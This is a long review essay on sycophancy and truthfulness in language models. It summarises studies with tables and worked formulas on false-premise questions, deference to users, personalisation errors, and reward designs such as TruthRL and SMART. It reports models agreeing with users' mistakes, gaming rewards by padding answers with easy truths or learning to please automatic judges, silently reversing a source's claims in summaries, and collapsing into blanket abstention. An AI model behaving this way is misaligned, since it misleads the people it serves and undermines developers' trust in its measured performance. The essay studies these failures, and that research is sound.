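In one example, which the researchers altered for privacy, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asks how to take out a splinter. She has stubbed her toe, and it has turned red. She urgently needs someone to examine it, because diabetes makes foot infections dangerous. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, and then explained how to do it.

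The researchers tested five models on 100 of the questions. They recorded whether each reply corrected at least one false assumption, and whether it still gave the information that the clinician had avoided giving. They then repeated the test after giving the models a list of the false assumptions, taken from the clinician's answer:

| Model | Corrected an assumption | Still answered on it | Still answered on it, given the list |
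|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |

At least 61% of GPT-5's replies must have done both, since 88% and 73% add up to 161%. In the ferry example, such a reply would tell the user that no ferry runs on Sundays and then explain how to catch the 18:30.

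The last column shows how much of the problem remains when a model can't have missed the mistake. Most of it remains for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the risky information about half as often once it had the list, so failing to notice the mistake mattered more for Claude. Sambara and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to treat answering the question as helpful, even when a good doctor would decline to answer it. This fits the earlier worry about raters who reward what the user asked for, but the study didn't examine these models' training.

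A reply that does both isn't always harmful, because a clear warning may be enough to stop someone. But the warning can be easy to overlook. In 3 of 10 GPT-5 replies that physicians reviewed, the warning made up 5% of the text or less. The study also didn't measure how often the models refuse to answer sound questions, so a model that corrected everyone would still score well.

### Treating the belief as evidence

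A model should sometimes change its answer because of what a user says. If a user mentions that the bus company yesterday moved its last departure to 20:10, a chatbot that sticks to its old timetable will mislead her. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that when models agree with users' factual mistakes, they are overusing this otherwise useful ability to adjust.

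One experiment tested four recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions they could answer correctly. Each question came with an added claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from a credible source, such as an expert or a lookup tool, than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a more reliable source supported different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer usually chose the source's.

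An unsupported claim was still more persuasive from the user than from a neutral third party. To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the researchers told them either that she would see the answer or that only a private grader would. Her false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases, which makes it less likely that the models agree deliberately to win approval. But training on people's approval could still have produced a habit of agreeing that persists when there is nobody to please.

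Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much a claim should count. If *A* and *B* are the possible answers and *u* is what the user says, then

*P*(*A* | *u*) / *P*(*B* | *u*) = [*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)] × [*P*(*u* | *A*) / *P*(*u* | *B*)].

Suppose that a model is 90% sure of *A*, so the odds are 9 to 1, and the user says the answer is *B*. With invented figures:

- Users like her say *B* 60% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when *A* is right. The odds fall to 9 × 0.2/0.6 = 3, so *A* is still 75% likely and the model should keep its answer.
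- A lookup tool returns *B* 98% of the time when it is right and 1% of the time when *A* is right. If the tool had said *B*, the odds would fall to about 0.09, and the model should switch.

Models can err by trusting a user as much as a tool (sycophancy) or by trusting a tool as little as a user (stubbornness). Shapira and colleagues found that models prone to one error tended to avoid the other. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted a trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts that warned models against deferring to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources, much as the warning in Cancer-Myth led models to correct patients who were right.

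Models don't weigh evidence very sensibly. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) presented 18 models with false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, worded in 19 ways. Appeals to authority were among the most persuasive, which is reasonable, but so were emotional appeals and commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France." A command adds no evidence, although the models may have treated it as an instruction to answer as if the claim were true. Hedged claims and reports of what somebody else believes were among the least persuasive. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones generally accepted the false claims less often.

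A model can also defer to another model. In Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), *Sycophancy Undermines Epistemic Vigilance in Cooperative Vision-Language Tasks*, two models each saw one picture and had to work out by talking whether the pictures were the same. The models often overlooked evidence in their own picture and agreed with their partner. For instance, if one said that its picture showed a red kite, the other might agree that its own did too, even though its kite was blue. The partner's claim is good evidence about the partner's picture but very poor evidence about the model's own. The researchers reduced such errors by shifting the models' internal activity away from a direction learned from unrelated examples of sycophancy.

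### What happens to the correct answer

When a model agrees with a mistaken user, it may have worked out the right answer and then dropped it, or it may never have worked it out. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, using questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly by itself but got wrong after the user stated a wrong answer.

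A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, the researchers converted the model's activity at the end of the prompt into probabilities for the four possible answers. All four stayed near 25% up to layer 16. After that, the probability of the right answer rose sharply if the user had given no opinion. If the user had suggested a wrong answer, the probability of that answer rose sharply instead, and the right answer did not take the lead first.

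To find where the opinion had its effect, they copied the activity at one layer from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far this restored the right answer:

*R* = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion).

Here Δ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the user's answer. If Δ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after copying, *R* is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.5, so copying has undone half of the opinion's effect. *R* started to rise around layer 12, several layers before the model settled on an answer. In a check without the opinion, the researchers swapped the letters of two answers, which changes the correct letter. Copying activity into this run at layers before 17 made almost no difference. The opinion therefore reaches the end of the prompt early and influences which answer the model then looks up.

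The researchers traced the effect of the user's opinion to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another. Switching these heads off removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy when the user gave no opinion. So the model still had the knowledge it needed to answer correctly. The opinion seems to have kept the model from retrieving that knowledge, rather than making it hide an answer it had already retrieved. However, the analysis focused on the end of the prompt, so it can't rule out that the model represented the right answer elsewhere. In the two other small models the researchers tested, the effect was spread across more heads.

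When the user only asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, a different set of heads suppressed that answer and promoted a new one, which is closer to abandoning something the model already had. A model's written reasoning may not show which process took place, because the reasoning can be sycophantic when the final answer isn't, or the reverse, as *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) notes for models that also take images.

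Accuracy on questions where the user gives no opinion also doesn't show whether a model can still learn from a user who is right. Shapira and colleagues tested something close to this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by setting 1,000 of the models' billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that supported giving in to users but mattered little for ordinary questions. The models became less sycophantic and their general abilities stayed almost the same, but they also accepted fewer correct answers from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers chose weights using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

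### Beliefs from earlier conversations

Many chatbots now store what users have told them. Developers usually add this history to the prompt, either as a short profile or as past messages found by a search. The history can help a model work out what someone means by "my usual order", but it can also affect answers that shouldn't depend on who is asking.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, call an error a personalisation-induced hallucination if the model answers correctly without the user's history and wrongly with it. They built a test with 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half can only be answered from the history, and the other half are factual questions whose answers shouldn't depend on it. Across three models and four ways of supplying the history, accuracy on the factual questions was between 8.8% and 40.4%, and it fell as the researchers included more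 of the history. They matched the factual questions to users' past conversations, so errors are probably less common when the history is unrelated to the question.

They also tested whether the errors spread to people who learn from a chatbot, using small language models as the learners. Each learner took questions it couldn't answer to a larger model and discussed them until it judged that it had learned enough. Learners scored 10.5 percentage points lower on average when their teacher had the history. People might be more sceptical than these learners, which had 1 or 3 billion parameters, but they don't always notice when a chatbot is agreeing too readily. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people used two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other, and only seven noticed a difference and described it in those terms. Many attributed the difference to how they had written their prompts.

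To reduce the errors, Sun and colleagues alter the model's activity while it answers. Let *h* be the activity at one layer without the history and *v* the change that the history causes, so that the activity with it is *h* + *v*. The method has three steps:

1. Find the layer where the history most changes the probability of the right answer.
2. Train a simple classifier on the activity there to estimate *p*, the probability that the history is distorting a factual answer.
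3. If *p* is above a threshold, subtract *v*. Otherwise add γ(*p* − 0.5)*s*, where γ sets the strength and *s* points from typical activity on personal questions to typical activity on factual ones.

If *p* is 0.2, the adjustment is −0.3γ*s*, which makes the model rely more on the history. If *p* is above the threshold, subtracting *v* leaves *h*, as though the history had no effect at that layer.

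For Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved messages, this raised accuracy on factual questions from 8.8% to 80.4%, while accuracy on personal questions hardly changed (34.8%, compared with 35.6%). The gentler adjustment alone raised factual accuracy only to 31.2%, so most of the benefit came from recognising when to remove the history's influence completely. IntPro's small model similarly learned to decide whether to look up a user's past behaviour.

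This works well on a test where each question either needs the history or doesn't. But to answer a question about the ferry, the chatbot may have to remember where the user lives and also correct her belief about Sundays. Removing the history would remove the mistaken belief along with the information needed to help her.

### When the user's account is all there is

A model can check a user's belief about ferry times against a timetable, but it often has no way to check her account of other people. If she asks whether a helpful colleague is really trying to undermine her, the model's only information about him is what she has told it.

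In *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) created situations of this kind with known answers. Language models played a group of people, one of whom had a hidden motive. The model playing the user then told an assistant what had happened, and the assistant had to choose between two possible motives. The researchers tested 12 models as the assistant.

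The majority view among ten raters who read the user's first message was right 88% of the time, and no model was right more than 81% of the time. A majority is usually more accurate than one person, so this doesn't show that models are worse than a typical friend. But the messages evidently contained clues that the models missed. When raters saw the events themselves, the majority was right 97% of the time, and the models also did better with the events, so the messages had left out some information.

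Several models often declined to choose, even though the prompt told them to. The researchers gave 0.75 points for declining and 1 for a correct answer:

score = (correct + 0.75 × declined) / total.

On this measure, a model that is right 50% of the time, declines to answer 40% and is wrong 10% scores 0.8, the same as a model that is right 80% of the time and wrong 20%. Which model is better depends on what the user would do after a wrong answer, such as confront a colleague who was only trying to help.

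In another condition, a single sentence in the prompt inclined the simulated user towards the wrong motive. The events stayed the same, but the models' answers changed with her framing. To avoid this, a model has to separate what she saw ("He asked for my figures twice"), which is useful evidence about the colleague, from what she concluded ("he's trying to catch me out"), which is mainly evidence about what she believes. Simply trusting her less wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would lose its only evidence.

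Clarifying questions could help separate the two, but longer conversations didn't consistently improve the models' answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues point out that each extra turn also gives the assistant another chance to adopt the user's view.

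## Whether one model can be trained for both

In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether instruction following conflicts with faithfulness to a document. They trained a model for one goal, then for the other, and measured what it lost, repeating the experiment in the opposite order. They didn't train intention inference, and a model can follow explicit instructions well but still miss everything the user leaves unsaid. But theirs is the clearest two-way experiment on a closely related pair of goals, and it also compares remedies.

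### Training for one goal, then the other

The researchers first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on three tasks that depend on a text: copying a short answer out of a passage, using a passage to answer a question in full sentences, and summarising news articles. They then trained it on about 257,000 instructions and replies from ShareGPT and similar collections, leaving out any that came with a text.

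GPT-4's ratings of how well the model followed open-ended instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. Faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55, as measured by an NLI model that checked whether sentences in the source entailed the sentences in the reply. Faithfulness fell only a little on copied answers, which counted as faithful if the same words appeared in the passage.

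Reply length explains only part of the drop in faithfulness. Replies in the instruction data averaged 305 tokens, compared with 76 for the news summaries, and a longer reply has more room for unsupported claims. The researchers looked separately at replies no longer than the reference answer and at replies more than 100 tokens longer. Faithfulness dropped substantially in both groups, though more among the longer replies.

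Every document task in the test included the instruction "Do not include new information beyond the given passages." The researchers added it so that the two goals would agree, since a model that got better at following instructions should also have got better at following this one, but it got worse. A likely reason is that the new training data contained only open-ended requests, where users usually want added information, and without continued training on document tasks the model became less likely to keep to the passages.

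To test the opposite direction, they took Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B already fine-tuned on ShareGPT, and trained it on the document tasks. It became more faithful, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%, from 0.79 to 0.49. These tasks teach short answers, and GPT-4 may have scored replies lower just for being short. In a random sample from one test set, the score fell by 36.8% overall and by 22.0% among replies whose length had hardly changed. Length may therefore account for about two fifths of the fall, but there is still a real loss.

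### Mixing the data and keeping the best replies

The obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of data at once. Wu and colleagues tried this, then added a method of their own called RESET, which works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on a mixture of instructions and document tasks.
2. Take some of the training prompts and have the model write several replies to each, varying how much randomness goes into the choice of words.
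3. Have automatic judges score every reply.
4. Keep the highest-scoring reply to each prompt.
5. Fine-tune the model briefly on 8,000 of these replies, 2,000 from each of four datasets.

The score in step 3 is

*S* = *s*_task + 2*s*_goal.

Here *s*_task measures how well the reply does the task, such as how closely a summary matches the reference summary. For an instruction, *s*_goal is GPT-4's rating, and for a document task it is faithfulness. In an invented example, one summary scores 0.35 for the match and 0.6 for faithfulness, and another scores 0.30 and 0.9. Their totals are 1.55 and 2.10, so RESET keeps the second.

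Training rewards the model for following instructions on some prompts and for being faithful on others, so no single reply is rewarded for both. But a hotel's chatbot would need to do both in one answer to help a guest who lands at midnight with a baby.

The table shows the results for Vicuna-7B, averaged over the test sets:

| Further training | Faithfulness, summaries and full answers | Faithfulness, copied answers | Instruction following |
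|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Document tasks only | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Mixture | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mixture, then RESET | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixture, then RESET-S | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

(The paper prints 0.85 as the first average for RESET, but the three scores behind it average 0.88. Vicuna's low starting scores are partly due to an unfamiliar prompt format.)

Plain mixing kept nearly all the faithfulness gained from document training and recovered most of the lost instruction following, though Wu and colleagues describe it as far from the ideal. If the two goals conflicted, a model trained on both should have scored well below the specialists on at least one. The result fits the view that the damage comes from the data, particularly from training on one kind at a time.

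RESET then improved faithfulness without reducing instruction following. The paper reports gains over mixing of up to 18.8% for RESET and 31.3% for RESET-S, each on a single dataset, but the average gains on summaries and full-sentence answers were about 11% and 15%. RESET-S used only 2,000 examples, chosen from twice as many candidates, and the researchers conclude that quality matters more than quantity. But they also replaced GPT-4 with a weaker judge, so the cause of the improvement isn't certain.

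A larger problem is that the same kinds of automatic judge selected the training replies and scored the final test, so the model may have learned to produce replies that those judges score highly. The researchers included test sets the model hadn't trained on to guard against this, and faithfulness on one of them, WikiSum, rose from 0.80 to 0.95. But the same kinds of judge scored these test sets too. If an NLI judge misses implied meanings, for example, the training replies it selected may have taught the model to copy its sources. The researchers acknowledge the risk and recommend trying other evaluators, including people.

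### Rewarding answers for being true

RESET fine-tunes on replies that have already passed a check. Reinforcement learning can instead check facts throughout training, and much then depends on how the reward turns facts into points. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared three rewards on Qwen3-8B, using prompts from real conversations with chatbots:

- **Quality:** a language model rates the whole reply from 0 to 10.
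- **Share of true claims:** software splits the reply into claims and checks each one against web pages.
- **All or nothing:** a reply gets 1 if nothing in it contradicts the web pages, and 0 otherwise.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Share of true claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
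| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training for quality alone made long answers slightly less accurate, much as the conflict view predicts. In one published example, correcting a factual error raised the quality judge's score by only 0.1, and the judge gave more weight to detail.

Rewarding the share of claims that are true made the answers more accurate but worse to read, because a model can raise that share by padding. A reply with six true claims and four false ones scores 60%, and adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 80% without correcting any errors. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a model for medical consultations, reports the same padding. Models can also avoid mistakes by saying less, a failure that *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found and tried to counter.

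Padding doesn't help under the all-or-nothing reward, since a single error still loses the whole reward. The trained model's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, mostly because they contained fewer false claims. The number of true claims hardly changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after).

This reward does not measure whether the model's replies are useful. A penalty for drifting from the starting model kept them useful, and when the researchers made that penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative replies. They also stopped training when a score on any general test fell by more than 10%, which partly guarantees the good result.

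The reward also checks for contradictions rather than support, so it measures factuality, not faithfulness. An invented detail passes if no page contradicts it. Like any check of literal meaning, the reward gives the stonewalling reply about the Sunday ferry the same score as the correcting one.

To separate those two, the reward must also account for what the user needs. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a human-preference model's score to its factuality rewards to keep the answers readable. But when scores are added, a false reply can still score well by being pleasing. Multiplying the scores prevents this. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the agreeable reply has a fit of 0.9 and the correction 0.5. If the checker always catches the falsehood, the products are 0 and 0.5. If it catches a share *c*, the agreeable reply averages 0.9(1 − *c*), which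 is more than 0.5 only when *c* is below 44%.

Multiplying makes the reward more robust, but developers would still need a fairly good checker. Baichuan-M3 uses a related design in which the penalty for false claims varies with how well the reply does its medical task. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies the check earlier, rewarding both a correct final answer and each reasoning step that the evidence supports.

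### Credit for saying "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) discourages guessing with a small change to the reward used in training. The ordinary reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so a model that is unsure does better by guessing than by admitting uncertainty. *TruthRL* raises the reward for admitting uncertainty to 0.

Both reward schemes give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a model with probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 1 on average by guessing. The ordinary scheme also gives −1 for admitting uncertainty, so guessing is never worse. If admitting uncertainty scores 0 instead, guessing is better only when *p* is above 50%.

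Wei and colleagues trained with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question. If the model says "I don't know" in two of eight attempts and is wrong in the other six, the new reward averages −0.75, so the two abstentions score above average and become more likely. If it is right in five, abstains in two and is wrong in one, the average is 0.5, so abstaining scores below average and becomes less likely. Under the ordinary reward, all eight attempts in the first case would get −1, so training wouldn't favor abstaining over a wrong answer.

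These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions, with retrieved documents to help:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Supervised, on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Credit for admitting uncertainty | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The model trained with credit for uncertainty gave 7.8 points fewer correct answers than the one trained with the ordinary reward, but also 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. Credit for uncertainty is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than about 27% as much harm as a correct one does good, as it obviously does when the question is about medicines. The ordinary reward is better for something like a pub quiz, where a wrong guess has no penalty.

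Fixed credit can also lead a model to abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained this way often quickly learn to abstain, sometimes on every question. Once a model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn 0 and none is better than the average, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce and the model keeps abstaining. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this collapse, and argues that the penalty for drifting from the starting model can fail at the same time. Wei and colleagues' models avoided the collapse. It seems most likely when the questions are too hard for the model, since abstaining then earns more than most attempts to answer.

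Abstaining is often the wrong response to a misunderstanding. "I don't know" is honest if the chatbot has no timetable, but the user who asks about Sunday's ferry needs to hear that no ferry runs that day. Under Wei and colleagues' reward, that correction earns 1 only if the reference answer contains it too. If the training questions never contain a mistake, the model doesn't practice correcting them and may learn to say "I don't know" whenever a question has no straightforward answer.

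### Resisting users who are wrong

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMART, a method that does train models on conversations with mistaken users. In some training cases the user's question contains an error. In others the user disputes a correct answer, saying something like "I don't think that is correct. Are you sure?"

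The training has two stages. In the first, the model explores many lines of reasoning about each case, branching more where it is less sure what to say next. In the second, reinforcement learning makes the successful lines more likely. A line earns a reward for ending in the right answer, and each step earns a further reward for making progress:

*r* = *H*(before the step) − *H*(after the step).

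*H* is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the answer. If the model gives two answers equal probability, *H* is 1 bit. If a step raises the probability of one of them to 90%, *H* falls to 0.47, and the reward for that step is 0.53 before scaling. In this form, the formula gives the same reward whether the model has become surer of the right answer or of the user's wrong one, so the reward for the final answer has to distinguish between these cases.

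Beigi and colleagues tested three models with 7 billion parameters. In the table, "Resisted" is the share of questions the model answered correctly even though the user had included an error. "Accepted" is the share of correct suggestions the model took up in a separate test, where the user tentatively suggested the right answer after the model had answered wrongly.

| Method | LLaMA2, resisted | LLaMA2, accepted | Mistral, resisted | Mistral, accepted | Qwen2.5, resisted | Qwen2.5, accepted |
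|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 4.2% | 75.2% | 9.3% | 60.9% | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement | 20.1% | 35.2% | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 28.0% | 47.8% | 31.4% | 35.9% | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 48.4% | 72.1% | 42.6% | 64.8% | 50.3% | 79.6% |

When users made no errors, the untrained models answered 48.9%, 48.4% and 56.7% correctly, so SMART recovered most of the accuracy lost to users' errors.

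The first two rows seem to show the trade-off between sycophancy and stubbornness that Shapira and colleagues described. A model that reasoned through the user's claim accepted most good corrections but resisted few errors, while one that had learned to disagree resisted more errors but rejected most good corrections. SMART did better than the fine-tuned model on both measures, so training a model to resist errors needn't stop it from accepting good corrections.

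However, the test of listening was rather easy because it used questions the model had already got wrong, where it may have been unsure and ready to accept any suggestion. The researchers would have to suggest another wrong answer to the same questions to see whether the model was recognizing correct answers or just accepting suggestions because it was unsure.

The skill also did not transfer completely. After SMART training, LLaMA2 scored 51.6% on disputed answers, but only 38.9% when the researchers reworded the challenge. On questions containing an error, it scored 35.2% when trained only on disputes, compared with 48.4% when trained on such questions. Part of what it learned was evidently how to handle familiar phrases.

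### Sources that the model believes are wrong

SMART rewards a model for sticking to what it learned in training. That helps factuality but can damage faithfulness, because the model may misreport a source that contradicts what it learned.

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested this with 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use almost the same words to present a claim as the finding of a large study, but one claim agrees with what models usually believe and the other conflicts with it. The model's only task was to summarise the document. The researchers counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. They then subtracted the share of faithful summaries for conflicting documents from the share for agreeing ones.

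Every model had a gap, between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. For three open models with versions from each stage of training, it grew most at the DPO stage:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 |

The models also failed in a different way after DPO. On sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, the larger Tülu model was faithful 90.9% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 36.3% after DPO. The share of summaries that reversed the source's claim without saying so rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Someone who wanted to rebut a leaflet and was given such a summary of it would think the leaflet was right.

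Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the cause is preference data in which faithful summaries of harmful claims were marked as the worse option. That can't be the whole cause, since the gap still grew by 11.5 points when they ran DPO themselves without the safety data. The overall figures also combine failures as different as refusing to write a summary, which doesn't mislead anyone, and silently reversing the document's claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on sensitive documents it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time.

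None of this training targeted intentions, but correctly understanding what the user is asking for would help. A user who asks for a summary wants to know what the document says, and a model can report that accurately and then add that the claim is false. Gemma 3 27B did so in about a quarter of the sensitive cases. A carelessly applied reward for truth would discourage this. For example, if a developer used Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward on summaries, an accurate summary of a false leaflet could score 0 for contradicting web sources.

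### Interpreting first and writing second

All these remedies train one network to do everything and rely on the reward to keep its replies truthful. Another approach is to have one part of the system interpret the request and another write the reply using only what the first part found. *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth* (Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a calendar assistant built this way. Suppose a user asks "Do I have any meetings tomorrow?"

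1. The assistant translates the question into a small program that searches the calendar for tomorrow's events.
2. It runs the program and gets a result, for example one event at 10:00.
3. Hand-written rules turn the program and its result into a grammar, which defines every sentence the assistant may use in reply.
4. A language model picks the most natural of these sentences, choosing one word at a time from those the grammar allows.

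If the rules describe the result correctly, the assistant can't state a time that isn't in the calendar, no matter how high a probability the language model gives it. When asked whether Pikachu was flying in the next day, an unconstrained model gave the time as 5:00 to 5:30, although its prompt contained the correct time, 4:00 to 4:30.

Crowdworkers judged 297 replies from each version and found 82.2% of the unconstrained model's replies truthful, compared with 91.6% for the constrained one and 92.3% for the reference replies. Relevance to the request also rose, from 93.3% to 96.6%. In a smaller test on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about bookings and travel, all 100 of the constrained replies were truthful, compared with 89 from an ordinary system.

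Neither test measures how well the system interprets users, though. In the calendar test, annotators supplied the correct program. In the booking test, a reply counted as truthful if it matched what the system had decided to do, even if the system had misunderstood the user. A perfect score therefore shows that the writing stage added no errors, but not that users got true answers.

The design does make misunderstandings easier to spot. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a meeting with Sarah Smith and the speech recogniser transcribes "Sarah" as "Tara". If the assistant says only that it has booked the meeting, the user will assume the booking is correct, but if it mentions Tara Smith, the user can correct it. Between people, that much detail would violate Grice's maxim of Quantity, but Fang and colleagues argue that a system that often mishears should say what it has understood.

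A truthful reply can still be unhelpful. When a user asked the assistant to find any events from last March, it replied "Looks like it", while the reference reply named the event and gave its date and time. The grammar allowed both replies, and the language model selected the short one.

A designer could write a rule that when the ferry chatbot finds no sailing on the day the user asked about, it must say so, much as Kaplan's CO-OP did, and then give the results of a second search for buses. Developers could train the interpreting part on implicature as much as they liked without teaching the writing part to invent anything, which is a stronger protection than any reward provides.

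But this approach is limited in scope. It took Fang and colleagues only hours to write 187 rules covering questions about a calendar, but nobody could write rules for everything people ask a general chatbot. IntPro divides the work in a looser way that does scale, with a small model inferring the intent and a larger one doing the task. However, the larger model writes freely, so it can still make things up.

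### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the heading "Seek the truth together", OpenAI asks its models to work out the user's goals, clarify assumptions and uncertain details, and give critical feedback when appropriate. OpenAI thus treats understanding users and correcting them as parts of the same job.

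*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on one version of the spec, lists "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" as user-level rules. Stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions and pointing out possible misalignments are guidelines, which rank lower. A model that followed all of these would give the correcting reply about the ferry, but one that followed only the two user-level rules could give the stonewalling reply, because that reply is neither a lie nor flattery.

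Anthropic says its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), has a crucial role in how it trains its Claude models and is the final authority on the character it wants them to have. The company aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with the document. This could help if it keeps one set of training examples from rewarding what another penalises. Such a conflict may have occurred when preference data taught models to misreport sources.

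Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, so developers have to test for it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the GPT-4o update measured sycophancy. Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. To show whether a model combines the two goals, a card would need to include scores for the same version on understanding requests with an unstated meaning and on answering truthfully. Ideally, the same conversations would test both, with some users who are mistaken and others who are right. Separate averages could look good even if the model gave most of its false answers to the users whose wishes it understood best.
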